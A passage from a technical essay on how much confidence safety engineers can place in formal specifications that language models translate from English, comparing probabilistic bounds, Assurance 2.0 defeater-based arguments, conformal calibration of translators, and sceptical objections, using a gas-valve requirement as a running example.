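3. Whether B is imperfect was settled when its developers finished it. If p_A is already known, learning that B is imperfect says nothing about whether A will fail on the next demand.
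4. So P(system fails) ≤ p_A × p_B.

If p_A and p_B are both 10⁻⁴, the system fails on at most one demand in 10⁸, so neither channel has to reach 10⁻⁸ by itself. Testing can support the figure for A, and proof together with challenges to the specification can support the figure for B.

The independence is conditional on the values of p_A and p_B, which assessors have to estimate in practice. If they see A fail in testing, they may suspect that the developers misunderstood the requirements, and so lose confidence in B as well. Multiplying the two estimates would then make the system look safer than it is.

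The product also covers only failures to act. Either channel can shut the plant down on its own, so A gives no protection if a misstated formula makes B act when it shouldn't. Needless action can be dangerous. In 1997, a stalling American Airlines aircraft rolled at more than 40 degrees per second. As its requirements specified, a monitor treated those roll rates as false data and triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' main displays.

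### When both channels depend on the same formula

To allow for faults that affect both channels, Littlewood and Rushby add a term C:

P(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B.

C is the assessor's probability of a shared fault, such as a misread requirement, and the formula assumes that such a fault makes the system fail on every demand. P_A and P_B are the assessor's estimates for the two channels if there is no shared fault. Littlewood and Rushby suggest 10⁻⁵ for C, 10⁻³ for P_A and 10⁻² for P_B, which gives a total of about 2 × 10⁻⁵. Lowering both P_A and P_B to 10⁻⁴ reduces their product to 10⁻⁸, but the total is still about 10⁻⁵ because C hasn't changed.

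Whether a mistranslated requirement counts towards C depends on who uses the formula. Suppose the formula has a 10⁻³ chance of being wrong. If engineers verify B against it, while a separate team builds and tests A from the original English, the mistranslation is one way for B to be imperfect. With P_A at 10⁻⁴ and P_B at about 10⁻³, the total is about 10⁻⁷ plus whatever remains of C. Both teams could still misread the English in the same way.

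If both teams work from the formula, the mistranslation belongs in C. The bound is then slightly above 10⁻³, ten thousand times the figure for separate teams, and the second channel offers almost no protection against this error. The bound is pessimistic, since a wrong formula might not cause a failure on every leak. But even if it caused one on only 1% of leaks, it would add 10⁻⁵, still far more than the product of the two channels' failure probabilities.

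The formula can also affect both channels in a less obvious way. A's team might write its code from the English but use the formula as its *test oracle*, which decides whether a test result counts as a failure. If the formula is G(alarm → F closed), a controller that reopens the valve too early will pass every test. Littlewood and Rushby accept that testing can support a figure of 10⁻⁴, but only if the oracle is sound.

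A fuel emergency on an Airbus A340 in 2005 shows how one mistaken idea can make both a system and its backup fail. Two computers managed the fuel, and the one rated healthier was meant to control the pumps, but it had lost the ability to send commands. A separate device monitored fuel levels, but the warning computer ignored its alarms unless both fuel computers had failed. Two engines stopped although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Littlewood and Rushby trace both problems to the same mistaken idea of what counted as a healthy computer, which was in the requirements for the fuel computers and the warning computer.

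### Doubt about the estimates

An assessor may be unwilling to give exact values for p_A and p_B but willing to say "I am 95% confident that p_A is below 10⁻⁵". Littlewood and Povyakalo give a rule for combining two such statements. If the assessor has doubt α that p_A is below a, and doubt β that p_B is below b, then the doubt that the system's probability of failure is below a × b is at most α + β. The product p_A × p_B can exceed a × b only if at least one of the two bounds is wrong, and the probability of that is at most α + β however the two beliefs are related.

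For example, an assessor who is 95% confident that p_A is below 10⁻⁵, and 95% confident that p_B is below 10⁻², can be at least 90% confident that the system fails on fewer than one demand in 10⁷. Rushby's *What Does V&V Actually Achieve?* applies the rule to a single program. If the probability that the program is imperfect and the probability that it fails if imperfect are each below 10⁻³ with 95% confidence, its failure probability is below 10⁻⁶ with 90% confidence.

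These results are weaker than they sound, because they don't cover the other 10% of cases. In the two-channel example, Littlewood and Povyakalo show that the average probability of failure could be as high as about 0.05, if the two 5% doubts coincide and the system is certain to fail whenever both bounds are wrong. An operator who wants the probability of failure on the next demand needs this average, which may be 500,000 times the claimed 10⁻⁷. If the assessor can also rule out any p_A above 10⁻³ and any p_B above 10⁻¹, the average is at most about 10⁻⁵.

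The same applies to a translated formula. Suppose an engineer is 95% confident that the translator gets fewer than one formula in a thousand wrong, but can't say how high the error rate might be otherwise. The engineer's probability that this formula is wrong could then be as high as about 5%, and a figure of 10⁻³ would be badly misleading. To lower that probability, the engineer needs either much more confidence that the error rate is below 10⁻³ or good reason to believe that it is not very high even if it exceeds 10⁻³.

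## The view that specification error is an objection to be answered before any number

Rushby, who in 2009 allowed a doubt of 10⁻⁴ for errors in formal statements, has since worked with the safety engineer Robin Bloomfield on Assurance 2.0, a method in which numbers come last. Its users write an *assurance case*, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system has some property such as safety. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) describes three layers of assessment. Assessors first check whether the argument is logically sound, then look for reasons to doubt it and deal with the ones they find, and only then assign probabilities.

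On this view, an engineer who says that the valve formula has a 5% chance of being wrong has stopped too early and should find out whether it is wrong. This check should come before any calculation because arithmetic can hide a faulty claim. If an assessor averages confidence over twenty claims, nineteen at 95% and one at 5%, the result is still about 90%, although the case may depend on the one at 5%.

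### The argument for the valve

A *claim* is a true-or-false statement about the system. *Evidence* is an observation, measurement or analysis that bears on a claim. An *argument step* leads from evidence or from lesser claims, called subclaims, to a parent claim. Bloomfield and Rushby want every step to be deductive, so that the parent must be true if everything beneath it is true. Most steps need a *sideclaim* to achieve this, which is a condition that must hold for the step to be sound. For example, an argument that deals with a plant's hazards one at a time needs the sideclaim that the list of hazards is complete.

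Suppose again that the model matches the plant and the proof checker is sound. The argument for the valve then has four parts:

- Top claim: after a leak alarm, the valve stays closed until an operator resets it.
- Subclaim: the controller satisfies G(alarm → (closed W reset)).
- Evidence for the subclaim: a proof that the checker has accepted.
- Sideclaim: G(alarm → (closed W reset)) states the requirement.

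The proof supports only the subclaim. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) treats a statement such as "source code x satisfies specification y" as a single claim in the case, with the verification done elsewhere. It also quotes Cliff Jones, a pioneer of formal methods, who wrote that whether a specification does something useful is "not susceptible to mathematical argument". The sideclaim therefore needs another kind of support.

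### How a misstatement breaks the step

A *defeater* is a specific reason to doubt a claim or a step in an argument. The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two kinds. A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to think a claim is false, such as a log showing that the valve opened before anyone reset it. An *undercutting* defeater is a reason to doubt that the premises support the conclusion, even if the premises are true. Later writers on assurance added *undermining* defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the evidence.

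Goodenough and Weinstock (2015), in *Using a Perfect Argument in an Imperfect World*, apply these distinctions to proofs. Engineers want to show that a system has a property P, but they prove a theorem Q about a model of the system. A bug in the proof is an undermining defeater, and the possibility that P and Q are not equivalent is an undercutting defeater.

If the too-weak formula G(alarm → F closed) replaces the intended one in the valve argument, the proof is valid and the subclaim is true, since the controller satisfies that formula. Only the sideclaim is false, but without it the step no longer establishes the top claim.

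Engineers could present the same argument for the controller that latches the valve shut and for the one that reopens it after ten minutes, so the argument doesn't show whether the top claim is true or false. Assurance 2.0 therefore has a third verdict, "unsupported", alongside true and false. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024) explain in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* that marking the top claim false would be the fallacy of denying the antecedent, because "if A then B" does not imply "if not A then not B".

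A doubt that nobody has yet investigated has the same effect. Once a reviewer attaches "I'm not sure about this formula" to the sideclaim, the top claim counts as unsupported until someone investigates the doubt. This is much stricter than the probabilistic treatment, where a 5% doubt about the formula lowers confidence in the guarantee by only about five percentage points. Even in a case with several hundred translated formulas, one open doubt leaves the top claim unsupported.

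### Defeaters for a formula, and what defeats them

"The formula may be wrong" is too vague to answer. Bloomfield and Rushby expect engineers either to dismiss a doubt like this or to make it specific enough to investigate. For the valve, engineers could make it specific in at least four ways.

| Defeater | How it might arise | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong operator | The translator wrote U instead of W | Showing that the formula allows a run in which the valve stays shut and nobody ever resets it |
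| Missing case | The translator did not consider a reset that coincides with an alarm | Proving from the formula that the valve is closed whenever the alarm sounds |
| Wrong scope | The translator left out the G, so the formula covers only an alarm at the first moment of a run | Showing that the formula excludes a run in which the alarm sounds an hour after start-up and the valve stays open |
| Misread term | *reset* is also true when the controller restarts after a power cut | A reviewer who has not seen the translation writes down what each symbol should mean, and engineers compare this with the wiring |

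Even the intended formula, G(alarm → (closed W reset)), allows the valve to be open in the missing case, where an operator is already pressing the reset button when the alarm starts. This is because "closed W reset" is true if a reset is happening now, whatever the valve is doing. An engineer who tries to prove the expected consequence, G(alarm → closed), will get this run back as a counterexample. The engineer can then either add a sideclaim that an alarm and a reset never coincide, and find evidence for it in the design of the button, or strengthen the formula to G(alarm → (closed ∧ (closed W reset))), where ∧ means "and".

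Software can carry out the first three checks in the table, but it can't detect a misread term, because a model checker treats *reset* only as a label. A person has to look for misread terms, preferably someone who hasn't already been persuaded by a plausible formula. *Assurance 2.0* suggests having a different team build a *countercase*, an argument that the claim is false. The second team has the easier job, since one strong defeater is enough. For the valve, it would look for a single run that satisfies the formula but lets gas into the plant.

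Some checks are worth much more than others. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend asking how much likelier the evidence E would be if the claim C were true than if it were false. One measure of this, which goes back to the wartime codebreaking of Alan Turing and I. J. Good, is

log [P(E | C) / P(E | not C)].

Suppose an engineer reads the valve formula aloud in English to the person who wrote the requirement. If that person would approve it 90% of the time whether it contains W or U, because both sound like "until", the likelihood ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the approval is no evidence about which operator is right. Now suppose the engineer describes the run in which nobody ever resets the valve, asks whether that run is acceptable, and compares the answer with the formula. If a W formula would pass this check 95% of the time and a U formula 5% of the time, the ratio is 19, so a pass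 is strong evidence for W.

A translator's benchmark score is weak evidence by this standard, because the score is the same whether a given formula is right or wrong. *Assurance 2.0* gives a similar example, in which engineers validated a test oracle against an earlier version of a system. If the requirements have changed since then, that validation is not evidence that the oracle is correct for the current version.

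Engineers also need to record how they answered each defeater. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) reviewed 46 papers and concluded that engineers still handle defeaters ad hoc and document them poorly. They propose a standard card that records, among other things, who raised a defeater, which version of the system it concerned and the conditions for reopening it. Those conditions matter for translated formulas because a small change to the English can lead the translator to write a new formula with new mistakes.

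### Indefeasibility and the doubts that remain

Engineers could raise doubts forever, so they need a rule for when to stop. In Assurance 2.0, they stop when the case is *indefeasible*, which means that no credible new information would change the verdict. This does not require certainty, because some doubts may remain if the engineers know about them and have consciously accepted them. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* states that a case is incomplete until its authors have dismissed each potential defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt.

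A *residual doubt* is a defeater that engineers have neither removed nor mitigated and that they accept because it poses little risk. To judge the risk, they combine the likelihood that they are wrong to accept the doubt with the worst thing that could then happen. Bloomfield and Rushby sort the results into four classes:

- Significant: one such doubt is already above the threshold for concern, so engineers must eliminate or mitigate it.
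- Minor: one such doubt is below the threshold, but many together might exceed it. An example is a warning from an automatic code analyser that a person has to judge by hand. Ten of these might be acceptable, but not a hundred.
- Manageable: a group of minor doubts whose number and combined severity stay below the threshold.
- Negligible: even many such doubts together pose little risk, as with warnings about coding style.

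Only negligible doubts and manageable groups of minor ones may remain at the final assessment.

Suppose the valve formula has come straight from a translator that gets 5% of its formulas wrong, and the worst consequence of an error is an open valve during a gas leak. A one-in-twenty chance of that would be significant at any threshold a plant is likely to accept, so the engineers have to examine the formula. The same 5% might be minor for a formula that controls a maintenance light. But in a batch of 200 such formulas, ten would be wrong on average, and someone who knows the plant would have to judge whether ten faulty lights are manageable.

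After the engineers have examined the valve formula, the remaining doubt is that their checks missed something. Bloomfield and Rushby allow residual doubts of this sort, such as the doubt that people who trace requirements by hand may make mistakes. But engineers can't classify such a doubt without some idea of how likely it is. If they call it minor, they imply that the chance of a wrong valve formula is now far below 5%. Even a rough judgment like "very low" is an estimate of probability, and they have to make it before they can declare the case sound. So this view doesn't keep numbers out of the earlier layers as completely as it first appears to.

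### Counting defeaters instead

Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, in *Eliminative Induction*, express confidence without a probability. They start from Francis Bacon's 1620 proposal that one can establish a theory by refuting the reasons it might be false. In *eliminative argumentation*, engineers list the reasons for doubting a claim, its evidence and the inferences between them, and grow more confident as they eliminate these defeaters. If they have eliminated three of the four defeaters in the table, their confidence is three out of four. This isn't a probability of 75%, since nobody has said that the four are equally likely or that there is no fifth.

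An engineer can act on such a count. An engineer who reads that three defeaters are gone, and that nobody has yet compared *reset* with the wiring, knows what to do next, and could not learn that from "95% confident". BlackBerry QNX, which makes an operating system for safety-critical products, adopted eliminative induction for its 2018 certification after several years of using Bayesian networks. The company describes the approach as "still not quantitative" but thinks it makes the assurance case more honest.

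The count depends heavily on how engineers draw up the list. If they split "wrong operator" into two defeaters, one for U and one for F, three out of four becomes four out of five, although nobody has learned anything. An engineer who thinks of a new defeater and can't answer it also gets a worse score than a colleague who never thought of it. And engineers can't combine "three out of four" with the failure rate of a pump to calculate the risk from the whole plant.

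Goodenough and Weinstock do calculate probabilities where they have measurements. In one example, a triangle has sides of 3 and 4 with a right angle between them, and they want 99% confidence that the third side is within 0.02 of 5. Pythagoras's theorem gives exactly 5, but once they allow for errors in measuring the two sides and the angle, their confidence is only 66%. They also list the defeater that the theorem might not express the claim about the physical triangle, but they don't calculate a probability for it. A ruler has a known margin of error, but it is hard to define an equivalent for the meaning of a sentence.

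### Whether a translated formula can be indefeasible

The main objection to the Assurance 2.0 view is that a translated formula seems unable to meet its standard. If a translator gets one formula in twenty wrong, then it is surely credible that this formula is wrong, and learning that it was would change the verdict. An engineer who knows the error rate could then never call the sideclaim indefeasible, so no case that relied on the translator would be complete.

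Bloomfield and Rushby could reply that the sideclaim is about this particular formula, after scrutiny. Its truth doesn't depend on whether a machine or a person wrote the formula. The translator's error rate gives engineers a good reason to look for mistakes. If they look in a way that would have exposed a U, a missing G or a forgotten case, and find nothing, the original rate no longer applies to the formula.

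For a formula as short as the valve's, this reply is convincing. *Alarm*, *closed* and *reset* can each be true or false, so there are eight possible states and only 64 runs in which one state is followed by a second that lasts forever. Those 64 runs are enough to distinguish G(alarm → (closed W reset)) from the U formula, the F formula, the version without G and the strengthened version. An engineer could go through all of them in an afternoon with someone who knows the plant. They could still both misunderstand what *reset* refers to, but they would have little reason left to doubt the formula's operators.

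The reply is weaker when formulas are long or when one engineer has to read hundreds of them. An error rate then matters again, but it is the rate among formulas that have passed the checks. If audits showed that one checked formula in fifty was still wrong, the objection that a particular formula is wrong too would again be credible. To answer it, the engineers would need to know how well their checks work, which is the kind of frequency that proponents of this view hoped to postpone.

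A case's authors can also judge it indefeasible without being fully confident in it. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that soundness is a human judgement and may rest on a hazard analysis, which nobody can declare perfect. In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) accept that if assessors are 90% confident that each of ten aircraft types is free of faults, they should expect one of the ten to have some. This resembles the preface paradox in philosophy, in which an author believes every sentence in a book but still expects the book to contain a mistake.

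It remains unclear how confident assessors must be before they may call a sideclaim true. In the 2025 report, Bloomfield and Rushby rework another team's example, where the sideclaim is that a list of hazards is complete. They say they would reject the argument outright if confidence in the sideclaim were 0.01%. At 85% they calculate confidence in the top claim, and they give no cut-off between the two. One assessor might therefore accept the valve formula at 85% while another required 99.9%, and each could claim to be following the method.

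### What is left for numbers

In that report, published in December 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby use numerical confidence to compare arguments, to see which parts of a case need more work and to decide how much evidence engineers can leave out for a less critical system. They don't use it to pass or fail the case, and a high figure can't make up for an argument that assessors have found unsound.

They consider sideclaims to be often the main source of residual doubt, and they multiply confidence in the parent claim by confidence in the sideclaim. If an assessor is 95% confident that the valve formula states the requirement, confidence in the top claim can't exceed 95%, however good the proof is.

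One of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples treats the correctness of a specification as a separate variable. The specification has a 99% chance of being correct, and the system has a 99% chance of being correct if the specification is, but only a 50% chance if it isn't. The system is then wrong about 1.5% of the time, and a third of those cases involve a wrong specification, although only 1% of specifications are wrong. A wrong specification also cuts the chance that the test oracle is correct from 95% to 2%, so testing may not reveal the problem. Bloomfield and Rushby say they plucked these numbers "from the air". They think the benefit comes from varying them to see which relationships matter.

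They give one historical warning against vague words and one against precise figures. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, officials understood "fair chance" in different ways. Before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the risk, while engineers had serious concerns about the seals in cold weather that they had not quantified.

The report ends with a formula for overall risk that has the same form as the one Ord and colleagues use, so an engineer could put the same q for the valve formula into either. But under Assurance 2.0, an engineer who notices a U in the valve formula where there should be a W has to correct it or show that this particular mistake does no harm, even if q was small and the plant still meets its target.

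## The view that the translator should be calibrated and allowed to abstain

An engineer with 200 translated formulas may not have time to examine each one as closely as Bloomfield and Rushby recommend. Another approach is to test the translator on requirements whose correct formulas are already known, and use the results to set a rule for accepting new formulas. The rule lets some through and withholds the rest for a person to check or rewrite. A suitable rule puts a mathematical limit on how often wrong formulas get through, whether the language model is weak or strong.

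### Conformal prediction

The limit comes from conformal prediction, a statistical technique for attaching a guaranteed error rate to the output of any predictive model. Suppose an engineer has a *calibration set* of 99 requirements whose correct operators are already known. The engineer asks a model for the operator ten times per requirement and scores each requirement by the share of wrong answers, so seven right answers out of ten give a score of 0.3.

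To capture the right operator 95% of the time, the engineer sorts the scores and takes the 95th smallest as the threshold, say 0.8. For a new requirement, the engineer keeps every operator that makes up at least 20% of the model's answers, because an operator that common scores 0.8 or less. If the model answers U seven times and W three times, the engineer keeps both, but if it answers U every time, the engineer keeps only U.

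The new requirement also has a score, although nobody can compute it without knowing the right answer. If the requirement is of the same kind as the others, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 100, so it has at least a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95. If it is, the score is no higher than the threshold, and the right operator is on the list.

This argument assumes only *exchangeability*, meaning that shuffling the old and new cases would leave their joint probability unchanged. *Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing* (2024) notes that this is a weaker assumption than independent draws from a single distribution. The argument still holds with a poor model, which only makes the lists longer.

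The 95% is an average over both the calibration set and the new case (*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, 2024). But an engineer usually calibrates only once, and according to *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (2022), the success rate with a particular data set may be well below the stated level.

### Building a formula one symbol at a time

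Sundarsingh and colleagues' system, ConformalNL2LTL, uses conformal prediction while it is still building the formula. It asks GPT-4o ten times for the next symbol and keeps the answers that are common enough. If one answer remains, the system adds it to the formula. If several remain, it asks a second model, DeepSeek v3, the same question and keeps only the answers that are common enough from both models. If there is still more than one, a person chooses.

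Each question depends on the answers to earlier ones, so individual questions are not exchangeable. Sundarsingh and colleagues therefore treat a whole translation as one case and score it by the step at which either model gave the correct symbol least often.

The user picks a success rate, such as 95%. This rate is an average over tasks drawn at random from the same source as the calibration tasks. In the experiments, the source was a set of 1,000 robot delivery and transport tasks. The rate doesn't apply separately to hard tasks or to any particular task. It also assumes that a person always picks the correct symbol when it is on the list. If no correct symbol is left, the person is supposed to notice and stop, and the translation counts as a failure. Such accuracy is hard to rely on when the choice is between U and W, which many of Greenman's students confused.

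With accuracy targets of 95%, 97% and 99%, the system got 94.4%, 96.8% and 99.2% of test translations right. People had to help with no more than 4% of the formulas, compared with 30% or more without the second model. Simply taking GPT-4o's most common answer at each step got 87.4% of formulas right.

The results were much worse on tasks from a different source, such as relaying messages or answering a user's questions. With a 95% target, 79.5% of the formulas were correct, and with a 99% target, 84.5% were. At the 95% target, the system asked a person for help with only 3.5% of these formulas, so there was little sign that the success rate had fallen by 15 percentage points.

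### Accepting or withholding a finished formula

Wang and colleagues leave the translator alone and decide only whether to accept what it produces. Their system, SCP-NL2TL, works as follows:

1. The translator writes a formula.
2. GPT-5.2 puts the formula back into English. GPT-5.4 compares this sentence with the original and gives marks out of 100 for logical structure, temporal operators, time limits and overall meaning. The back-translation score is one minus the average mark, expressed as a fraction.
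3. The translator attempts the same requirement five times. The disagreement score is the share of attempts that fall outside the largest group of equivalent formulas.
4. The average of the two scores is the formula's overall score, and a high one is a bad sign.
5. The system accepts the formula if its overall score is at or below a threshold, and otherwise withholds it.

One test instruction said that if a first condition holds, then a second does, and that this must "always hold for the first 3 to 12 time units". The translator applied the time window to the whole if-then rule, while the reference formula applies it only to the second condition. GPT-5.4 gave scores of 95 for logical structure and 40 for time limits. The back-translation score was 0.318, compared with 0.045 for a correct formula in the same logic, and the system withheld the faulty formula.

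The threshold comes from *conformal risk control*, which extends conformal prediction to other kinds of error. The user sets a budget α for the *joint risk*, the probability that a translation is both accepted and wrong, counted over all inputs. Suppose there are n calibration examples, and a given threshold would have accepted K wrong formulas among them. The system uses the highest threshold for which

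(K + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

With 200 examples and a budget of 0.10, K can be as high as 19, since 20/201 is just under 0.10.

This works because the new translation and the 200 old ones are exchangeable, so each of the 201 is equally likely to be the new one. We can hold out each in turn and set the threshold using the other 200. Any held-out formula that is wrong but accepted must be among the 20 wrong formulas with the lowest scores. Otherwise, the threshold would also have let in at least 20 wrong formulas from the other 200, and the rule allows only 19. So at most 20 of the 201 translations can be accepted errors, and the chance that the new one is an accepted error is at most 20/201.

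Formulas with equal scores have to go in or stay out together, which limits how small the budget can be. If L₀ wrong formulas are in the group with the best score, the smallest budget the system can meet is

(L₀ + 1) / (n + 1).

Below this floor, the system has to withhold every formula. Five attempts can produce only a few different disagreement scores, so ties are common. In one test with 600 calibration examples, the floor for the disagreement score alone was 0.270, which implies that 161 wrong formulas shared the best score. Averaging in the back-translation score broke many ties and lowered the floor to 0.048. An engineer can calculate the floor before using the system.

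A threshold on back-translation doesn't limit the error rate unless someone calibrates it. Liu and colleagues, for example, set theirs by hand, at 75% similarity between the original and the back-translation. It kept 67.7% of the items. A solver gave the right verdict on 94.2% of those, compared with 94.46% of all the items, so discarding a third of the items didn't increase the share of right verdicts. The similarity score was still somewhat informative, since 98.3% of formulas with a similarity of at least 90% matched the reference, compared with only 54.1% of those below 70%.

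### What the tests found

Wang and colleagues tested their system on LTL, on signal temporal logic (STL), which is like LTL with time limits, and on SpaTiaL, which adds spatial relations. The main translators were GPT-5.2, given twenty worked examples, and a fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B. A third translator, a fine-tuned T5, made errors only about 2% of the time, too few for a useful test. Stronger models now exist, so the error rates will probably become outdated before the method does.

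The table gives results for three tiers of each benchmark, in order of increasing formula size, with a joint-risk budget of 0.10.

| Logic and translator | Formulas wrong before selection | Joint risk after selection |
|---|---|---|
| STL, GPT-5.2 | 42.3%, 43.4%, 55.1% | 0.069, 0.097, 0.094 |
| LTL, GPT-5.2 | 64.9%, 50.3%, 50.3% | all withheld, 0.077, 0.098 |
| SpaTiaL, LLaMA-3-8B | 3.7%, 14.9%, 30.9% | 0.035, 0.095, 0.088 |

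The researchers tried six budgets on each tier, 54 settings in all, and averaged each result over 100 random splits of the data. Joint risk never exceeded the budget by more than one standard error. In five settings the budget was below the floor, and the system withheld everything.

The scores themselves were less impressive. When GPT-5.2's repeated attempts at an STL formula all agreed, the formula was still wrong 37.5% of the time. In these cases, a wrong formula had a worse back-translation score than a right one only 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The too-strong valve formula could easily pass both checks, because a translator that translates "until" as U will probably do so in all five attempts, and the back-translation will probably contain "until" as well.

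Newcomb and Ochoa found a similar problem with their requirement about manual override. Four of their six models got it wrong in all five attempts, so more attempts by any of those four might never have produced a correct formula that disagreed with the wrong ones.

In LTL, the shortest formulas had the highest error rate, and the system was also worst at telling which of them were correct. Nearly all the mistakes were wrong operators or misplaced brackets. Writing U instead of W is a wrong-operator mistake.

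Wang and colleagues also set the threshold on one tier of STL formulas and used it on another, which breaks exchangeability. In all six combinations, joint risk exceeded the budget of 0.10, ranging from 0.109 to 0.151. Adding a filter that withholds any instruction too unlike a stored set of earlier ones brought four of the six back within budget. The shifts between tiers were fairly mild, since all the tiers came from the same benchmark. A plant's safety requirements would probably differ far more from a set of robot instructions.

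### From joint risk to doubt about an accepted formula

Joint risk is not the number an engineer needs for a guarantee. Once the system has accepted the valve formula, the engineer wants to know how likely an accepted formula is to be wrong:

P(wrong, given accepted) = P(accepted and wrong) / P(accepted).

With all three STL tiers pooled and a budget of 0.10, the system accepted 34.7% of translations, so up to 0.10/0.347, or about 29%, of the accepted formulas could be wrong. For SpaTiaL, it accepted 88.9%, so up to about 11% of the accepted formulas could be wrong. For LTL, the logic of the valve formulas, it accepted nothing at this budget when the tiers were pooled.

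Before selection, about 48% of the STL formulas were wrong. Withholding two thirds of them lowers the guaranteed limit on the error rate among accepted formulas to 29%, which is still very high. A rule that accepted 21% of the formulas at random would also meet the joint-risk budget, because 48% of 21% is about 0.10, yet nearly half of the formulas it accepted would be wrong. A joint-risk guarantee therefore has to be reported with the acceptance rate, because alone it doesn't show that accepted formulas are any better than rejected ones.

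Even a score that ranked every correct formula above every wrong one would not solve this, because the rule accepts as many formulas as the budget allows. After accepting all the correct ones, it would accept wrong ones until it had used up the 0.10. It would accept 62% of translations, and about 16% of those would be wrong. The engineer would have to choose a smaller budget to reduce that share.

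Bayat and Jungers (2026), in *NL2RCtrl*, state that their guarantee covers joint risk, not the risk among accepted cases. To build a controller from a requirement, their system asks DeepSeek V4 Pro for ten translations, groups the equivalent ones and joins the most common versions with "and". Calibration determines how many versions to join. A controller that satisfies the combined formula is safe if that formula implies the intended one, even if the two are not equivalent. For instance, joining the too-weak valve formula to the intended one gives a formula equivalent to the intended one.

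With a budget of 0.10, this system issued no controllers. With a budget of 0.15, it issued them for 84.55% of requirements, and the measured joint risk was 13.49%. So the combined formula did not imply the intended one for about 16% of the controllers it issued, though some of those controllers may still have behaved correctly. With a single translation and no calibration, the figure was about 26%.

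Which risk to control depends on the purpose. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (Bai and Jin, 2026) recommends the joint kind when there is a fixed limit on total harm, and the other kind when every case the system accepts should be low-risk. The joint kind therefore suits a plant that can tolerate ten faulty maintenance lights per hundred requirements, while the other suits an operator who relies on one valve and needs the accepted formula to be low-risk.

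The risk among accepted cases is harder to control because the number of accepted cases is itself random, as *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) explains. Selection can also break exchangeability, because an engineer who sets the acceptance threshold from the calibration cases alone treats the new case differently from the rest. In *Selective Conformal Risk Control*, Xu, Guo and Wei (2025) avoid this by including the new case when they set the threshold. They can then bound the average error among accepted cases directly, provided that enough calibration cases pass the same threshold.

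### How many examples a small risk takes

Rushby's budget allowed a doubt of about 10⁻⁴ for errors in formal statements. To certify a joint risk that low, the threshold rule requires (K + 1)/(n + 1) to be at most 10⁻⁴, where n is the number of calibration pairs and K is the number of translator errors the threshold accepts on them. An engineer would therefore need at least 9,999 requirements paired with their correct formulas, even if the threshold accepted no errors. A single accepted error would raise the minimum to 19,999.

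That still certifies only the joint risk. If the system accepts 34.7% of translations, certifying a doubt of 10⁻⁴ about each accepted formula takes about 28,800 pairs. Xu and colleagues' method gives the same figure, because it needs at least 9,999 accepted examples. The real number would be higher, since a threshold that strict would make the system accept fewer formulas.

The experiments used between 200 and 600 calibration examples. With 600, the smallest certifiable joint risk is 1/601, or about 0.17%. The true joint risk of the chosen threshold also varies more between calibration sets when the sets are small. With 200 examples, a budget of 0.10 and no ties, its standard deviation is about two percentage points.

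More data would help only if the reference formulas were accurate enough. To measure an error rate of one in 10,000, people would have to produce thousands of formulas with hardly any mistakes, and the researchers in Greenman's study fell far short of that.

### What an average leaves out

Calibration gives an engineer a bound with stated assumptions, and anyone can test the bound by drawing new requirements from the same source and counting the errors. No such test supported Rushby's 10⁻⁴. If the valve requirement resembled the calibration examples, an assessor could use the 29% or the 11% as q, the probability that the valve formula is wrong. The system also lists the formulas it withheld, which a person can examine first.

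But the bound describes a stream of formulas, and the operator depends on a single formula. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) explain in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* that exact guarantees for individual cases are impossible without assumptions about how the data arise. According to *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025), when cases can vary continuously, any method with such a guarantee would have to give a useless answer, such as a list of every possible option.

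Requirements differ widely in difficulty, so a bound that is correct on average could hide a very high error rate on the rare, awkward ones, which may matter most in a safety case. In Newcomb and Ochoa's results, at least 97% of attempts succeeded on five of the 15 requirements, while fewer than half succeeded on three others. Engineers can calibrate separately for each type of requirement, as Wang and colleagues did for their tiers. But each type then has fewer examples and a higher floor, and an unusual requirement may not belong to any type that has examples.

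The bound also assumes that the reference formulas are correct. Wang and colleagues found 114 instructions in their benchmark with conflicting references. Even a single reference can be disputed. The instruction about 3 to 12 time units, for example, could just as well have the meaning expressed by the withheld formula. Sundarsingh and colleagues acknowledge that some of their instructions have two reasonable readings and that they marked one reading as wrong. If a later user of the system prefers that reading, the guarantee may no longer hold.

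The reference formulas could even favour the mistake in the valve formula. In one example from Bayat and Jungers' prompt, if a robot is in a blue area, it must stay in a green one until it reaches a yellow one. This instruction has the same form as the valve requirement, and the answer given in the prompt uses U. That may be right for a robot that has to reach its destination. But if an engineer calibrated a translator on references that follow this convention, the too-strong valve formula would count as correct and a formula with W as an error.

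## The view that no credible probability can be had

A sceptic holds that nobody can support a probability of error for a particular translated formula, and that an unsupported figure is worse than none because people will rely on it. The sceptic can accept that the valve formula may well be wrong and still refuse to say how likely that is. This objection applies to all three earlier views. Rushby starts from a probability, Assurance 2.0 needs at least a rough one to decide which doubts are minor, and calibration produces one for a stream of formulas.

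### Which error rate applies

An error rate describes a class of cases, and each case belongs to many classes. The valve requirement contains the word "until", concerns safety, and has a formula with three basic statements. Each description picks out a different set of past translations, with a different error rate. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem.

For the valve, the error rate depends heavily on the choice of class. In Newcomb and Ochoa's results, 3% of attempts at a simple "until" requirement failed, compared with about 25% across all 15 requirements. When Wang and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on LTL formulas with exactly three basic statements, half were wrong. In the planning language that Dantas and colleagues discuss, at least 65% were wrong.

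An error rate also applies only to the model and prompt it was measured on. By the time experts have graded a few hundred translations, the engineer may have switched to a newer model. The newer model will probably make fewer mistakes, but nobody will know how many fewer, or whether the remaining ones are harder to spot.

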